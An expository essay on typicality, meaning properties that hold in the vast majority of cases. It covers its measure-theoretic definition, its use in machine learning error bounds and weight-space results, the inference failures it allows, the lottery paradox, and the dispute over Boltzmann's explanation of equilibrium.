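# Typicality: Properties That Hold in the Vast Majority of Cases, and Their Use in Machine Learning Theory

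## What it means for a property to be typical

A property is typical of a collection when nearly everything in the collection has it. Physicists, mathematicians and philosophers use the word in this sense to reason about collections too large to check one member at a time. In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann argued that the overwhelming majority of a gas's possible starting conditions lead it to equilibrium fairly soon. Much of machine learning theory now consists of claims with the same form. Many everyday claims also have this form, such as that people are typically less than seven feet tall or, as Wilhelm notes in *Typical* (2019), that bobcats typically have short tails.

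A property is typical if it holds in the vast majority of cases. In *How Typical!*, Badino gives the example of a national lottery, where winning nothing is typical because the vast majority of tickets win nothing. Similarly, if a computer program has learned from examples to name the subject of a photograph, and it is right for 99.99% of the photographs people send it, then correct answers are typical of that program. A typical property can still have exceptions, since somebody wins the lottery and the program gets one photograph in ten thousand wrong.

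### The parts of a typicality claim

Neither claim is complete. Badino points out that such a claim requires a set of individuals, a property, and a procedure for counting how many of the individuals have the property. "Nearly" also needs a threshold, the largest share of exceptions allowed. For the lottery, the set might be the tickets sold for one draw, the property winning nothing, the procedure counting each ticket once, and the threshold one in a thousand. Changing any of these can change whether the property is typical. For example, if the procedure instead weights each ticket by the money it pays out, losing tickets have zero weight, and winning nothing is no longer typical.

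Counting will not do for infinite collections, or where some members should weigh more than others. The general tool is a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of cases in such a way that the size of a whole is the sum of the sizes of its separate parts. Length and area are measures, and so is a plain head count. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1. Let Γ be the collection, P the property, μ a measure that gives Γ a finite size above zero, and E the exception set, that is, the members of Γ that lack P. Then P is typical in Γ when

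μ(E) / μ(Γ) < ε

for some small threshold ε. Wilhelm, in *Typicality First*, puts the same idea the other way round: the set of cases with P is very nearly as large as Γ itself. (Mathematicians have other ways of calling an exception set small, by cardinality or by topology.)

*Probability as typicality* (Volchan, 2006) gives the example of 200 coin tosses, which have 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences. If each sequence is counted once, those with fewer than 50 or more than 150 heads make up less than a trillionth of the total, so having between 50 and 150 heads is typical at any threshold down to one in a trillion. The sequence of 200 heads is atypical because it lacks this property, which nearly all sequences have, even though with a fair coin it has the same probability as every other sequence, 2⁻²⁰⁰.

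The example also shows why a measure need not be a probability. Badino compares counting the black balls in a box with finding the probability of drawing one. Counting requires only the box, but finding the probability requires an assumption about how the balls are drawn. A typicality claim is first a claim about size, and it becomes a claim about what will probably happen only if we add such an assumption.

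### How small is small enough?

Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, turn the definition into a formal logic by adding an operator, Typ, that attaches to sentences of ordinary propositional logic. Γ is now a large set of possible worlds, and Typ(φ) is true when φ is false at a share of Γ smaller than ε. (Strictly, some measurable set of worlds at which φ is true must leave out less than that share, because the full set of worlds at which φ is true may have no well-defined size.) Typ(φ) is true at every world in Γ or at none, because whether φ is typical depends on the whole collection. A winning ticket, for example, still belongs to a lottery in which tickets typically lose. Typ differs from "it is true that" because Typ(p) and Typ(q) can both be true while Typ(p and q) is false.

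Badino thinks that no value of ε separates a vast majority from a simple one, so choosing a value always involves some convention. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) accepts the vagueness as intended, and holds that in many cases typicality needs no formal definition. Crane and Wilhelm take the threshold to depend on context. Physicists who say that gases typically move to states of higher entropy may be using an ε as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the exceptions are extremely rare. Biologists who say that cells typically pump a certain number of sodium ions in a given time may need an ε of only 10⁻⁴. Crane and Wilhelm think the rival view, that a single ε is correct everywhere, misunderstands the concept. The only limit they consider necessary is that ε be below one half, since a typical property must at least hold more often than not.

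Whether the photograph program's correctness counts as typical depends on the threshold. It is typical at a threshold of one in a thousand. It just fails at the biologists' 10⁻⁴, because the inequality is strict and the exceptions make up exactly that share. It misses the physicists' standard by 96 orders of magnitude. A sensible choice of threshold would presumably depend on how serious a wrong answer would be, which the definition does not take into account.

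Psychologists use "typical" to describe how well a single exemplar represents its category (Dieciuc, 2019). For example, a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich (Read the Sequences, *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*). The vast-majority sense instead applies to a property across a whole collection, and it doesn't require judging which member is the best specimen.

### Always, almost surely, with high probability

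Several mathematical phrases lie close to "typically", and swapping one for another can turn a true statement into a false one.

"Always" allows no exceptions. Every sequence of 200 tosses contains at most 200 heads.

A property that holds "almost surely" can have exceptions, provided that the set of exceptions has measure zero. If a fair coin is tossed forever, heads will almost surely come up at least once. An endless run of tails is possible, but it has measure zero because the chance of n tails in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. There can even be infinitely many exceptions. Volchan cites Émile Borel's 1909 theorem that almost every number between 0 and 1 is normal, meaning that each block of k digits appears in its decimal expansion with limiting frequency 10⁻ᵏ. Uncountably many numbers are not normal, and Volchan noted in 2006 that nobody knew whether π or √2 was normal.

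"With high probability" usually describes events that depend on a growing number n. Janson (2011), in *Probability Asymptotics*, defines such an event as holding with high probability if its probability tends to 1 as n increases. For example, in n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads lies between 49% and 51% with high probability. Exceptions can still be common for a particular n, and at n = 100 they make up about three quarters of all sequences. Learning theorists also use the phrase for a fixed problem, to mean "with probability at least 1 − δ" for some stated small δ. Janson warns that many writers in combinatorics have written "almost surely" when they meant only that a probability tends to 1.

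A property holds for all but finitely many cases if it has finitely many exceptions, a definition that requires no measure. For example, every prime except 2 is odd. But a finite set of exceptions need not be negligible, since a measure on the primes could put half its weight on 2.

A property can hold with high probability and still fail infinitely often, as an example adapted from Janson shows. A machine breaks down on day n with probability 1/n, independently of every other day, so it runs on day n with high probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the machine almost surely breaks down on infinitely many days. The breakdowns do become rarer over time, with about fourteen expected in the first million days.

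A property that holds almost surely is typical at every threshold ε > 0, and one that holds with high probability, in Janson's sense, is typical at any given ε > 0 once n is large enough.

### Models, samples and failures

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to tell from colour and softness whether a mango is good. If the shopper scores each feature from 0 to 1, every mango becomes a point in a square. A model divides the square into a region marked "good" and the rest. The simplest models do this with a straight line, and a few numbers determine the line's position. In a neural network, the corresponding numbers are the weights. There may be billions of them, and together they determine which function the network computes.

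The mangoes that the shopper has already bought, tasted and labelled form the training sample. A learning algorithm takes the sample and returns a model. Standard theory assumes that the sample and all later mangoes come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution over mangoes and their labels. The input distribution is the corresponding distribution over mangoes alone.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's answer is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of this loss over the distribution is the probability that the model misjudges a new mango. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this probability the true risk, and many others call it the generalisation error. The average loss over the training sample is the empirical error. The shopper can calculate the empirical error but can only estimate the generalisation error.

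A failure, finally, is an incorrect response. This is the convention of *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which defines a model's probability of failure as

Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x),

where the sum runs over the possible inputs x, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model f errs on x and 0 if it does not, and Pr_X(x) is the relative frequency with which x occurs. The sum is just the measure of the exception set under the input distribution. To say that this probability is below ε is to say that correctness is typical of the inputs at threshold ε. The sum does not depend on how many different inputs fail. One photograph that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the traffic contributes as much as a billion obscure photographs that together account for the same share.

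György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that typical correctness is the wrong goal for systems meant to carry out deductive reasoning. They propose that such systems aim instead at exact learning, which requires a correct answer on every well-formed input. Exact learning minimises the largest expected loss on any single input rather than the average loss over a distribution. If each input has one right answer, a model that is right on 99.99% of inputs has an average loss of 0.0001 but a worst-case loss of 1, the same worst case as a model that is always wrong. György and colleagues accept that exactness is generally unattainable where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition, and base their argument on tasks such as arithmetic, where clear rules determine what is correct.

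### Typical of what?

So far the model has been fixed and the collection has consisted of inputs, such as photographs, weighted by the input distribution. Learning theory also makes typicality claims about two other collections, and readers cannot tell from the word "typically" alone which collection is meant.

A typicality claim can be about training samples. Another shopper would have bought different mangoes, and the same learning algorithm would have returned a different model. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the classical guarantee for an algorithm that picks, from a sufficiently simple class of models, one with the fewest errors on the sample. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the chosen model's generalisation error is within ε of the best in the class. Here δ limits the probability of exceptions, and ε is a margin of error.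 If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, the guarantee is that at least 95% of samples, by measure, lead to a model whose error is within two percentage points of the best. The exceptions are unlucky samples, such as one in which every mango is unripe. Low generalisation error is itself a statement about inputs, so one typicality claim can contain another.

The collection can also consist of networks, meaning settings of the weights. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent a prompt as a list of numbers and use that list to predict the next word. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same list.

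They fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights. Under their assumptions this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, they construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different representations. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give any two different prompts the same representation also form a set of measure zero. Random initial weights therefore avoid this set with probability one. They also show that any finite number of ordinary training steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, cannot move the weights into it.

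Exceptions do exist and are easy to build. If two words in the vocabulary have the same initial vector, any two prompts that differ only by swapping those words will have identical representations, which is called a collision. The theorem also treats weights as real numbers of unlimited precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of weights to a coarse grid, as one way to create collisions. To support the theorem, they ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

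Confusing these collections can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose a laboratory trains ten thousand networks and finds that, over all pairs of a network and an input, one answer in ten thousand is wrong. Every network might err on 0.01% of its inputs. Correctness is then typical of the inputs to each network, but no network is error-free. Alternatively, 9,999 of the networks might never err, while anyone using the remaining one gets only wrong answers. Being error-free is then typical of the networks.

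## What follows from a typical property, and what does not

A property that holds for every member of a collection also holds in every part of the collection, under any weighting of its members, and together with any other property that holds for every member. If there are any exceptions, all of these inferences can fail. One can usually calculate how badly they fail in a line or two of arithmetic.

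If P is typical and every case with P also has Q, then it does follow that Q is typical, because every exception to Q is also an exception to P. For example, if "p and q" is typical, then p is typical and so is q. Crane and Wilhelm prove this, and they also prove that the converse is false.

### Joining typical properties

The counterexample has 100 worlds, and a sentence is typical if it is false at less than one tenth of them. The sentence p is true at 91 worlds, and q is true at 90 of those and at one other. Each is false at nine worlds, so each is typical. But p and q are both true at only 90 worlds, so their conjunction is false at ten and is not typical.

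Typicality can be lost in the same way when we infer q from "if p then q" and p. Let p again be true at 91 worlds, and let q be true at 82 of those and nowhere else. "If p then q" is false only at the nine worlds where p is true and q is false, so it is typical, and so is p. But q is false at 18 worlds, so it is not typical. Standard logics of necessity allow the inference from "necessarily, if p then q" and "necessarily p" to "necessarily q", but Crane and Wilhelm's logic does not allow the matching inference for "typically".

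The loss has a limit, called the union bound. If E₁ and E₂ are the exception sets of two properties, then

μ(E₁ ∪ E₂) ≤ μ(E₁) + μ(E₂).

The combined set of exceptions consists of E₁ and the part of E₂ that lies outside E₁. These parts do not overlap, and the second is no larger than E₂, so the size of the combined set is at most the sum of the sizes of E₁ and E₂. Repeating this argument for k properties, each with exceptions of relative size at most ε, shows that all k hold together except on a set of relative size at most kε. The exact size of that set depends on how much the exceptions overlap. It is at most ε if every property has the same exceptions, and it equals the sum of the individual sizes if no case is an exception to more than one property.

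Suppose a system fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of at least one failure in k uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ. For a thousand uses this is just under 0.001, almost exactly the union bound. The chance passes one half after about 693,000 uses and is about 63% for a million, where the union bound is 1 and so gives no information. Success is therefore typical of single uses at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, but a run of a million successes is less likely than not. Reducing the failure probability of each use to 10⁻⁸ keeps the chance of any failure in a million uses to at most 1%. The union bound guarantees this even if the failures are not independent.

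### Subgroups

The photograph program of the previous section is right on 99.99% of the photographs people send it. A diver who only takes pictures under water may still find it unreliable. Let S be a subgroup that makes up a share s of the whole collection. The exceptions inside S cannot outnumber all the exceptions there are, so

μ(E ∩ S) / μ(S) ≤ ε / s.

Suppose a program gets 100 out of a million photographs wrong. If 1,000 of the photographs show underwater scenes, all 100 errors could be among them, and a diver who uses the program only on underwater scenes would see an error rate of 10%. If only 100 showed underwater scenes, the program could get every one of them wrong. The overall error rate would have to be 10⁻⁷ or lower to guarantee 99.99% accuracy on a subgroup of one in a thousand photographs, however the errors are distributed.

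The exception rate can rise much less in a large subgroup than in a small one. If S contains all but a ten-thousandth of the cases, an overall exception rate of 10⁻⁴ can rise inside S only to about 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴. Even that small rise can mean that a property that barely met the threshold for being typical no longer meets it inside S. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) examines which rules of inference are valid when "x follows from a" means that x has a high enough probability given a. One rule that fails is cautious monotony, which would let us keep only the cases with one typical property and conclude that every other typical property is still typical among them.

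A property that is typical in every part is also typical in the whole if the parts do not overlap, because the overall share of exceptions is then a weighted average of the shares in the parts. If the parts overlap, the overall share can be higher than the share in any part. For example, two albums might have 91 photographs in common, which the program gets right, and nine more each, which it gets wrong. The error rate is 9% in each album, but together they contain only 109 different photographs, and the program is wrong about 18 of them, or 16.5%.

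### A different distribution

Often the collection stays the same and the weights change. Suppose P is the distribution on which somebody tested the program, and Q is the distribution it now faces. Let M be the largest value of the density ratio, which for separate inputs is just Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which x has become more common. Then Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every input, and adding this up over the exception set gives

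Q(E) ≤ M · P(E).

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose night scenes made up 1% of the test photographs and make up 20% of the new ones, with no change within the night scenes or within the daytime scenes. Night scenes are now 20 times as common and daytime scenes slightly rarer, so M is 20, and an error rate of 10⁻⁴ can rise to at most 2 × 10⁻³. It reaches that figure if all the errors are on night scenes, and falls a little if they are all on daytime scenes.

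The subgroup bound is a special case. Restricting to a subgroup of share s multiplies the probability of each member by 1/s and makes everything else impossible, so M is 1/s.

Without a bound on M, a low error rate under P does not limit the error rate under Q. Someone could repeatedly send the program a single photograph that it gets wrong, and the error rate would be 100%. If Q gives positive probability to an input that had probability zero under P, the ratio is infinite, and even a property that held almost surely under P can fail every time under Q. Other restrictions on Q can still help. If 99% of the inputs come from the old distribution and 1% from some unknown source, the error rate cannot exceed 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01, or about 1.01%. This bound is about a hundred times the old rate, and no test on the old distribution can bring it below 1% without some knowledge of the new source.

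### Nearly all models on each input, or every input for nearly all models

Claims about collections of models raise a further difficulty because they involve two collections, the models and the inputs. Nearly all models can be right on each input even though no model is right on every input. Suppose there are ten thousand networks and ten thousand inputs, both numbered, and each network is wrong only on the input with its own number. Every network then makes one error, but only one network in ten thousand is wrong on any given input.

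The reverse inference is valid. If all but a share ε of the networks are correct on every input, then on any given input at most a share ε are wrong.

The claim about each input does imply a weaker claim about most models. If at most a share ε of the models fail on any given input, then the failure rate averaged over all models and inputs is at most ε. Markov's inequality then limits how many models can have a high failure rate. Suppose a share m of the models each have a failure rate of a or more. They contribute at least m · a to the average, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero, so m · a ≤ ε and m ≤ ε/a. Setting a = √ε gives m ≤ √ε. For example, if the average failure rate is 10⁻⁴, at most 1% of the models fail on 1% or more of their inputs. This bound can be reached, since 1% of the models might each fail on 1% of the inputs while the others never fail. Other choices of a give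 other bounds. With a = 0.1, at most 0.1% of the models fail on 10% or more of their inputs.

Suppose that for each input, the exception set, meaning the models that lack the property on that input, makes up at most a share ε of all models. By the union bound, the share of models that fail on at least one of N inputs is then at most Nε. If ε is 0.01%, this limit is 1% for a hundred inputs, but it reaches 100% for ten thousand and is no longer informative. Exception sets of measure zero are easier to handle, because even countably many of them together have measure zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues could therefore treat one pair of prompts at a time and still conclude that almost every setting of the weights gives different prompts different representations.

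### Typical losses and average losses

Suppose a house worth a million dollars has a 10⁻⁴ probability of burning down in a given year. The owner's typical and median losses from fire are both zero, but the mean loss is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁴, or 100 dollars. An insurer who charged the typical loss would collect nothing and could not pay claims. If the insurer covers a million such houses and the fires are independent, it should expect about 100 fires, and its total loss for the year is typically between 70 and 130 million dollars, even though the typical losses for the individual houses add up to zero.

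If a loss is typically zero (nonzero with probability at most ε) and never exceeds L, its mean is at most εL. If the loss has no upper bound, its mean can be infinite. Suppose the loss is 4 with probability 10⁻⁴/2, 16 with probability 10⁻⁴/4, 64 with probability 10⁻⁴/8, and so on, and is otherwise zero. The probability of a nonzero loss is only 10⁻⁴, but the mean is infinite because each successive value contributes twice as much to it as the one before.

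If losses are never negative, a small mean limits how large typical losses can be. By Markov's inequality, if the mean loss is 100 dollars, the probability of losing a million dollars or more is at most 10⁻⁴.

### From typicality to belief

So far the inferences have gone from one size to another. But somebody with a single gas, photograph or lottery ticket in front of them wants to know what to believe about it, and no statement about the size of a set settles this without some further rule. Wilhelm (2025), in *The Typical Principle*, proposes one. Take an agent A and a proposition p. Write e for A's total evidence, meaning the conjunction of everything in it, Γ for the collection of physically possible worlds, and Γₑ for those of them at which e is true. The Typical Principle is:

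If p is typically true in Γₑ, and e supports that fact, then A is rational only if A believes p.

Belief here is all or nothing, as opposed to a degree of confidence.

The conditions deal with some of the failures described above. Amber, the scientist in Wilhelm's examples, knows that gases typically spread out to fill their containers. A colleague tells her that he has prepared this particular gas so that it will not. Spreading out is still typical among all possible gases, but it never happens in the worlds that fit her evidence, so the principle does not require her to expect it. In effect, Amber has to use the narrowest subgroup that her evidence picks out. Without such a condition, she could end up with contradictory beliefs, since p is typical among the worlds where p is true and not-p is typical among the rest.

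The restriction to physically possible worlds, with sizes given by measures that appear in the physical laws, rules out contrived weightings. Wilhelm imagines a measure that puts all its weight on one world where electrons have positive charge. Electrons typically have positive charge under that measure, but that is no reason to believe they do. A person's evidence must also support the claim that the property is typical. Someone who has lived only in a hot, dry place may not know, on first touching snow, that it typically melts on the fingers, and so need not believe that it will.

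Statisticians have a rule with nearly the same name that works in the opposite direction, from data to theories. In the basic form given in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025), we can fairly treat a theory as falsified if the data look sufficiently different from what the theory leads us to expect.

### The lottery

The best-known difficulty for any rule of this kind is the lottery paradox, which Kyburg first presented at a meeting in 1959, as Makinson recounts. In Wilhelm's version, there are 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and Amber's evidence leaves 1,000 possible worlds, one for each possible winner. "Ticket 1 loses" is false at only one of these worlds, so it is typical at any threshold above one in a thousand, and Amber should believe it. The same goes for every other ticket. Under the conjunction principle, anyone who should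 believe x and should believe y should also believe "x and y". Amber should then believe that every ticket loses, although she knows that one wins.

Each of the 1,000 propositions fails in exactly one world, and no two fail in the same world. The union bound therefore holds with equality, and the exception sets together cover all of Γₑ, so no world satisfies every proposition.

Wilhelm keeps the Typical Principle and rejects the conjunction principle. He points out that his principle never supports two incompatible beliefs, because if p holds at nearly all worlds, anything incompatible with p can hold at only a few. The union bound extends this to larger sets of beliefs. If a set of typical propositions cannot all be true, their exception sets together cover Γₑ, so the set must contain more than 1/ε propositions. At a threshold of one in 500, any 500 beliefs that the principle supports are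 jointly consistent, but Amber's thousand lottery beliefs are inconsistent with her knowledge that there is a winner.

He has two reasons for blaming conjunction. First, rejecting the Typical Principle would not avoid every version of the paradox, because philosophers also derive it from conjunction and other principles. His example is the Principal Principle, on which someone who knows an event's chance, and has no evidence that overrides it, should be confident of the event to exactly that degree. Second, conjunction alone generates the preface paradox, which Makinson published in 1965. In that paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but writes in the preface that some errors must remain.

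Neither reason seems decisive. The Principal Principle concerns degrees of confidence, so a further rule is needed to get from high confidence that a ticket will lose to the belief that it will. The usual candidate is the Lockean thesis. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* defines it as the claim that it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is rational to be confident of it beyond some threshold close to 1. So these versions of the paradox need both a step from "almost certain" to "believed" and the conjunction principle, and giving up either one removes the contradiction.

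The preface paradox also needs an assumption besides conjunction to produce a contradiction. Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, observes that the author contradicts herself only if the errors in earlier books of the same kind justify her in believing that this one contains an error, and not just that it very probably does. Without that assumption, conjunction commits her to believing that her book contains no falsehoods, which is not a contradiction, though Smith accepts that it is a serious drawback.

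Wilhelm could use a stronger example, which Smith takes from Praolini. An author has good grounds for each of the 100 claims in her book, but an all-knowing and truthful referee tells her that one of them is false. Whatever sort of evidence she had, she seems justified in believing each claim and also in believing that not all of them are true. Smith replies that the referee's report removes her justification for the claims with the weakest support and does not affect the rest. This is plausible if the claims range from "two and two is four" to the passenger numbers of a railway station. But if all the claims were equally well supported, his rule would remove her justification for every one of them.

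Giving up the conjunction principle also has drawbacks. Smith doubts that believing each of several things differs psychologically from believing all of them together. Someone who writes "true" under each of P₁ to Pₙ in a truth table, and then hesitates at the column for their conjunction, seems not to know how to fill in the table. According to Douven, giving up the principle was the first response to the lottery paradox, but most philosophers later came to think the drawbacks were too great.

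We give up less if we keep conjunction and track the error it adds. Makinson proposes something like this, a restrained use of conjunction as a "lossy" rule with calculable error bounds. If a hundred beliefs have exceptions of 10⁻⁶ each, their conjunction has exceptions of at most 10⁻⁴, so we can accept it at a threshold just above that. Amber's lottery beliefs can't all be joined this way, but most everyday reasoning joins only a few beliefs at a time.

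None of this answers the objection that conjunction is not the source of the paradox. In a chapter of the Douven volume, Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. On her view, Amber may be confident that ticket 1 will lose but should not believe it, so the paradox does not arise. Nelkin's thesis still allows beliefs that could turn out false. She thinks it rational to believe that she will be in Munich next month, because her evidence includes her own plans and a receipt for the plane ticket, even though a cancelled flight is more likely than a win in a million-ticket lottery. In the lottery, the only evidence is the count of tickets, which is exactly the kind of evidence the Typical Principle relies on.

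Wilhelm and Nelkin would probably disagree about one of Wilhelm's own examples, in which Amber has never seen a gas and has only deduced from a theory that nearly all gases spread out. Wilhelm thinks she can rationally believe that the gas in front of her will spread out. If a fact about nearly all gases is enough to justify this belief, it is hard to see why a fact about nearly all tickets is not enough in the lottery. Nelkin could answer that a physical theory also explains why gases spread out, whereas nothing about ticket 1 explains why it loses. In that case Amber's belief would be rational partly because of the explanation, and not only because spreading out is typical. Wilhelm argues elsewhere in the paper that typicality and probability are distinct, but in the lottery both rest on the same count of 999 in 1,000. His answer shows that one can consistently keep the Typical Principle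 by giving up conjunction, but not that the principle is right about lottery tickets.

Some philosophers look for a stricter condition on belief. Leitgeb, as Douven reports, requires that confidence be high and stay high if one learns something one currently regards as possible. Amber's confidence that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, but it would drop to one half if she learned that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2. On this account, even if a property is typical overall, one may not believe that a case has it if the property is not typical in some subgroup the case might belong to. What one may believe then depends on which possibilities one considers. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, applies Leitgeb's theory to the courts and argues that they should convict exactly when it is rational to believe that the defendant is guilty.

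Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, instead limits how many high probabilities count as predictions. He defends a version of the old rule that events of high probability are practically certain. Many mathematicians and philosophers regard the lottery paradox as a decisive objection to this rule. Shafer's predictions must be made in advance and have simple proofs, and he remarks that we cannot make five billion of them. One of his examples is an old French state lottery that drew five numbers out of 90, which gave 43,949,268 possible combinations. The government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. If we predict that each of a hundred named players, with one guess apiece, will fail to guess all five, the union bound implies that the chance of any of these predictions being wrong is less than three in a million.

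## Choosing the measure, and whether typicality explains

Everyone agrees that each combination in the old French lottery should count once. For the points on a line or the states of a gas, we have to choose another way to judge the size of a set. Two reasonable choices can make opposite properties typical of the same collection.

### Cardinality, measure and topology

Cardinality compares sets by pairing off their members, and an infinite set is small in this sense if it is countable, meaning its members can be written in a list. A measure such as length adds up how much of the line a set covers. Topological smallness depends on how a set is spread out. A set is nowhere dense if every interval contains a shorter interval that misses the set, and meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

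Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, asks why measure should settle which sets we can neglect. His example is the rational numbers, which have measure zero even though there are infinitely many of them. But the rationals are also countable and meagre, so they are small by cardinality and Baire category as well as by measure. The Liouville numbers are a better example of how these tests can disagree, since they have measure zero but are uncountable and have a meagre complement.

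A Liouville number is an irrational number that fractions approximate extremely well. For every n, some fraction p/q with q ≥ 2 lies within 1/qⁿ of it. One example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in each decimal place whose position is a factorial (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on) and a 0 everywhere else.

The Liouville numbers have measure zero. For each q, the numbers between 0 and 1 that lie within 1/qⁿ of a fraction with denominator q have total length at most 2/qⁿ⁻¹. For n = 20, the lengths for all q from 2 upwards add up to less than four millionths, and the sum approaches zero as n grows. For every n, each Liouville number between 0 and 1 lies in at least one of these sets, so the Liouville numbers in that interval have total length zero.

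Yet the numbers that are not Liouville numbers form a meagre set. For each n, let Uₙ be the set of numbers that lie within 1/qⁿ of some fraction p/q, with q at least 2, but are not equal to it. Every interval contains such a fraction, and hence a shorter interval inside Uₙ, so the numbers outside Uₙ are nowhere dense. The non-Liouville numbers are those outside at least one of U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, which makes them a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A typical number is therefore not a Liouville number when judged by length, but is one when judged by topology. Cardinality does not settle the matter, because both sets have as many members as the whole line.

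The same conflict affects coin tossing. By the usual measure, the share of heads approaches one half in almost every infinite sequence of tosses. In the topological sense, where two sequences are close if they agree on many initial tosses, the share of heads in nearly every sequence keeps swinging between almost 100% and almost 0%. Whatever the first thousand tosses are, a long enough run of heads will bring the share above 99%, and an even longer run of tails will then bring it below 1%. Real coins do not behave this way, which is a good reason to use a measure for questions about frequencies, though that reason comes from experience and not from the meaning of "most".

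Wilhelm sees no conflict between these notions, since each makes precise a different and respectable idea of size. That seems right, but anyone who explains something by saying that most cases are like it has to defend the idea of size they are using. Similarly, what most neural networks do can depend on whether the measure is over their weights or over the functions they compute.

### Boltzmann's gas

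The main dispute over typicality concerns gases. If someone removes a partition that holds a gas in the left half of a box, the gas spreads through the whole box and never gathers on the left again. But the laws governing the molecules allow both processes. Reversing the velocity of every molecule after the gas has spread would make it return to the left half.

Goldstein sets out and defends Boltzmann's explanation in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001). A microstate gives the position and momentum of every molecule. This takes 6N numbers for N molecules, so each microstate is a point in a 6N-dimensional space called phase space. An isolated gas keeps the same energy, so its microstate stays on the energy surface, the set of all microstates with that energy.

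A macrostate is a much coarser description. To define one, we divide the possible positions and momenta of a single molecule into small cells and specify roughly how many molecules are in each. Many microstates fit the same description, and together they fill a region of the energy surface. The Boltzmann entropy of the gas is a constant times the logarithm of that region's volume.

These regions differ enormously in size. A molecule that can be anywhere in the box has twice as much room as one confined to the left half, so letting all N molecules move through the whole box multiplies the volume by 2ᴺ. With 10²⁰ molecules, the microstates in which the gas looks evenly spread, called the equilibrium region, take up nearly the whole energy surface. Goldstein puts the relative volume of everything else at about 10^(−10²⁰). He concludes that the laws of motion would have to be "ridiculously special"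 to keep a gas out of equilibrium for long, unless its starting microstate were ridiculously special.

Two of Boltzmann's critics pointed out that exceptions must exist. Loschmidt observed that a gas that has spread out will contract if its molecules' velocities are reversed. Zermelo cited a theorem of Poincaré, which implies that almost every gas that starts in the left half of its box will eventually return there. Boltzmann accepted both points, since he was only claiming that exceptions are rare. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of a thousand ones has a nonzero probability, then decides that his dice are loaded because he has never seen such a run. Goldstein estimates the return time at about 10^(10²⁰), a number so large that it hardly matters whether the unit is seconds or years.

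A gas that begins in the left half of a box is atypical of the energy surface. In a laboratory, we can explain this by the person who put it there, but that person depended on other low-entropy states, and the chain leads back to the early universe. Goldstein cites Penrose's estimate that the universe began in a region occupying one part in 10^(10¹²³) of its phase space. He therefore adds a hypothesis about the initial state of the universe. His typicality claim is then that the overwhelming majority of microstates within that tiny initial region lead to the increase in entropy that we see.

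### Size and the laws of motion

Frigg objects that the size of a region does not determine whether a system moves into it. If the laws left every molecule where it was, the equilibrium region would be just as large, but a gas in the left half of a box would stay there. Frigg takes another example from Uffink. The path that a gas follows through the energy surface has measure zero, so the microstates off the path are typical, but the gas never reaches them.

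Goldstein does require that the laws of motion not be ridiculously special. Frigg finds this condition uninformative without an account of which laws are special. He quotes Bricmont's remark that harmonic oscillators, such as ideal weights on springs, do not approach equilibrium. Their law of motion is one of the simplest and most common in physics, and few people would have called it ridiculously special before learning that it was an exception.

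In another version of the argument, Goldstein and Lebowitz claim that, in every macrostate except equilibrium, entropy will next increase for nearly all microstates. Frigg replies that this does not follow from the size of the equilibrium region. The other macrostates together make up so little of the energy surface that entropy could fail to increase for all their microstates without changing what is typical of the whole. The claim holds in one simplified model, the Kac ring, but numerical work by Lavis suggests that it fails in another, the baker's gas.

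Even if the property held in every macrostate, a gas might not reach equilibrium. Suppose a gas has spread through three quarters of its box, and that entropy will next fall for only a share ε of the microstates that fit this description. Because the laws work equally well in reverse, the share of these microstates that have just come from lower entropy is also ε. Our gas came from lower entropy, so it belongs to a subgroup the same size as the exception set. The subgroup bound from the previous section, ε/s, then equals 1, so it does not rule out that every gas that has spread this far from a smaller volume is about to contract. Frigg makes a closely related argument, and credits a point of this kind to the Ehrenfests in 1912.

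One remedy, which Frigg adapts from Albert, is to consider only the microstates that could have developed from the known starting macrostate. Goldstein already does this in his claim about the initial state of the universe. Someone must still show that nearly all of those microstates lead to higher entropy under the actual laws. In *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, Werndl (2013) says that this kind of behaviour is extremely difficult to explain.

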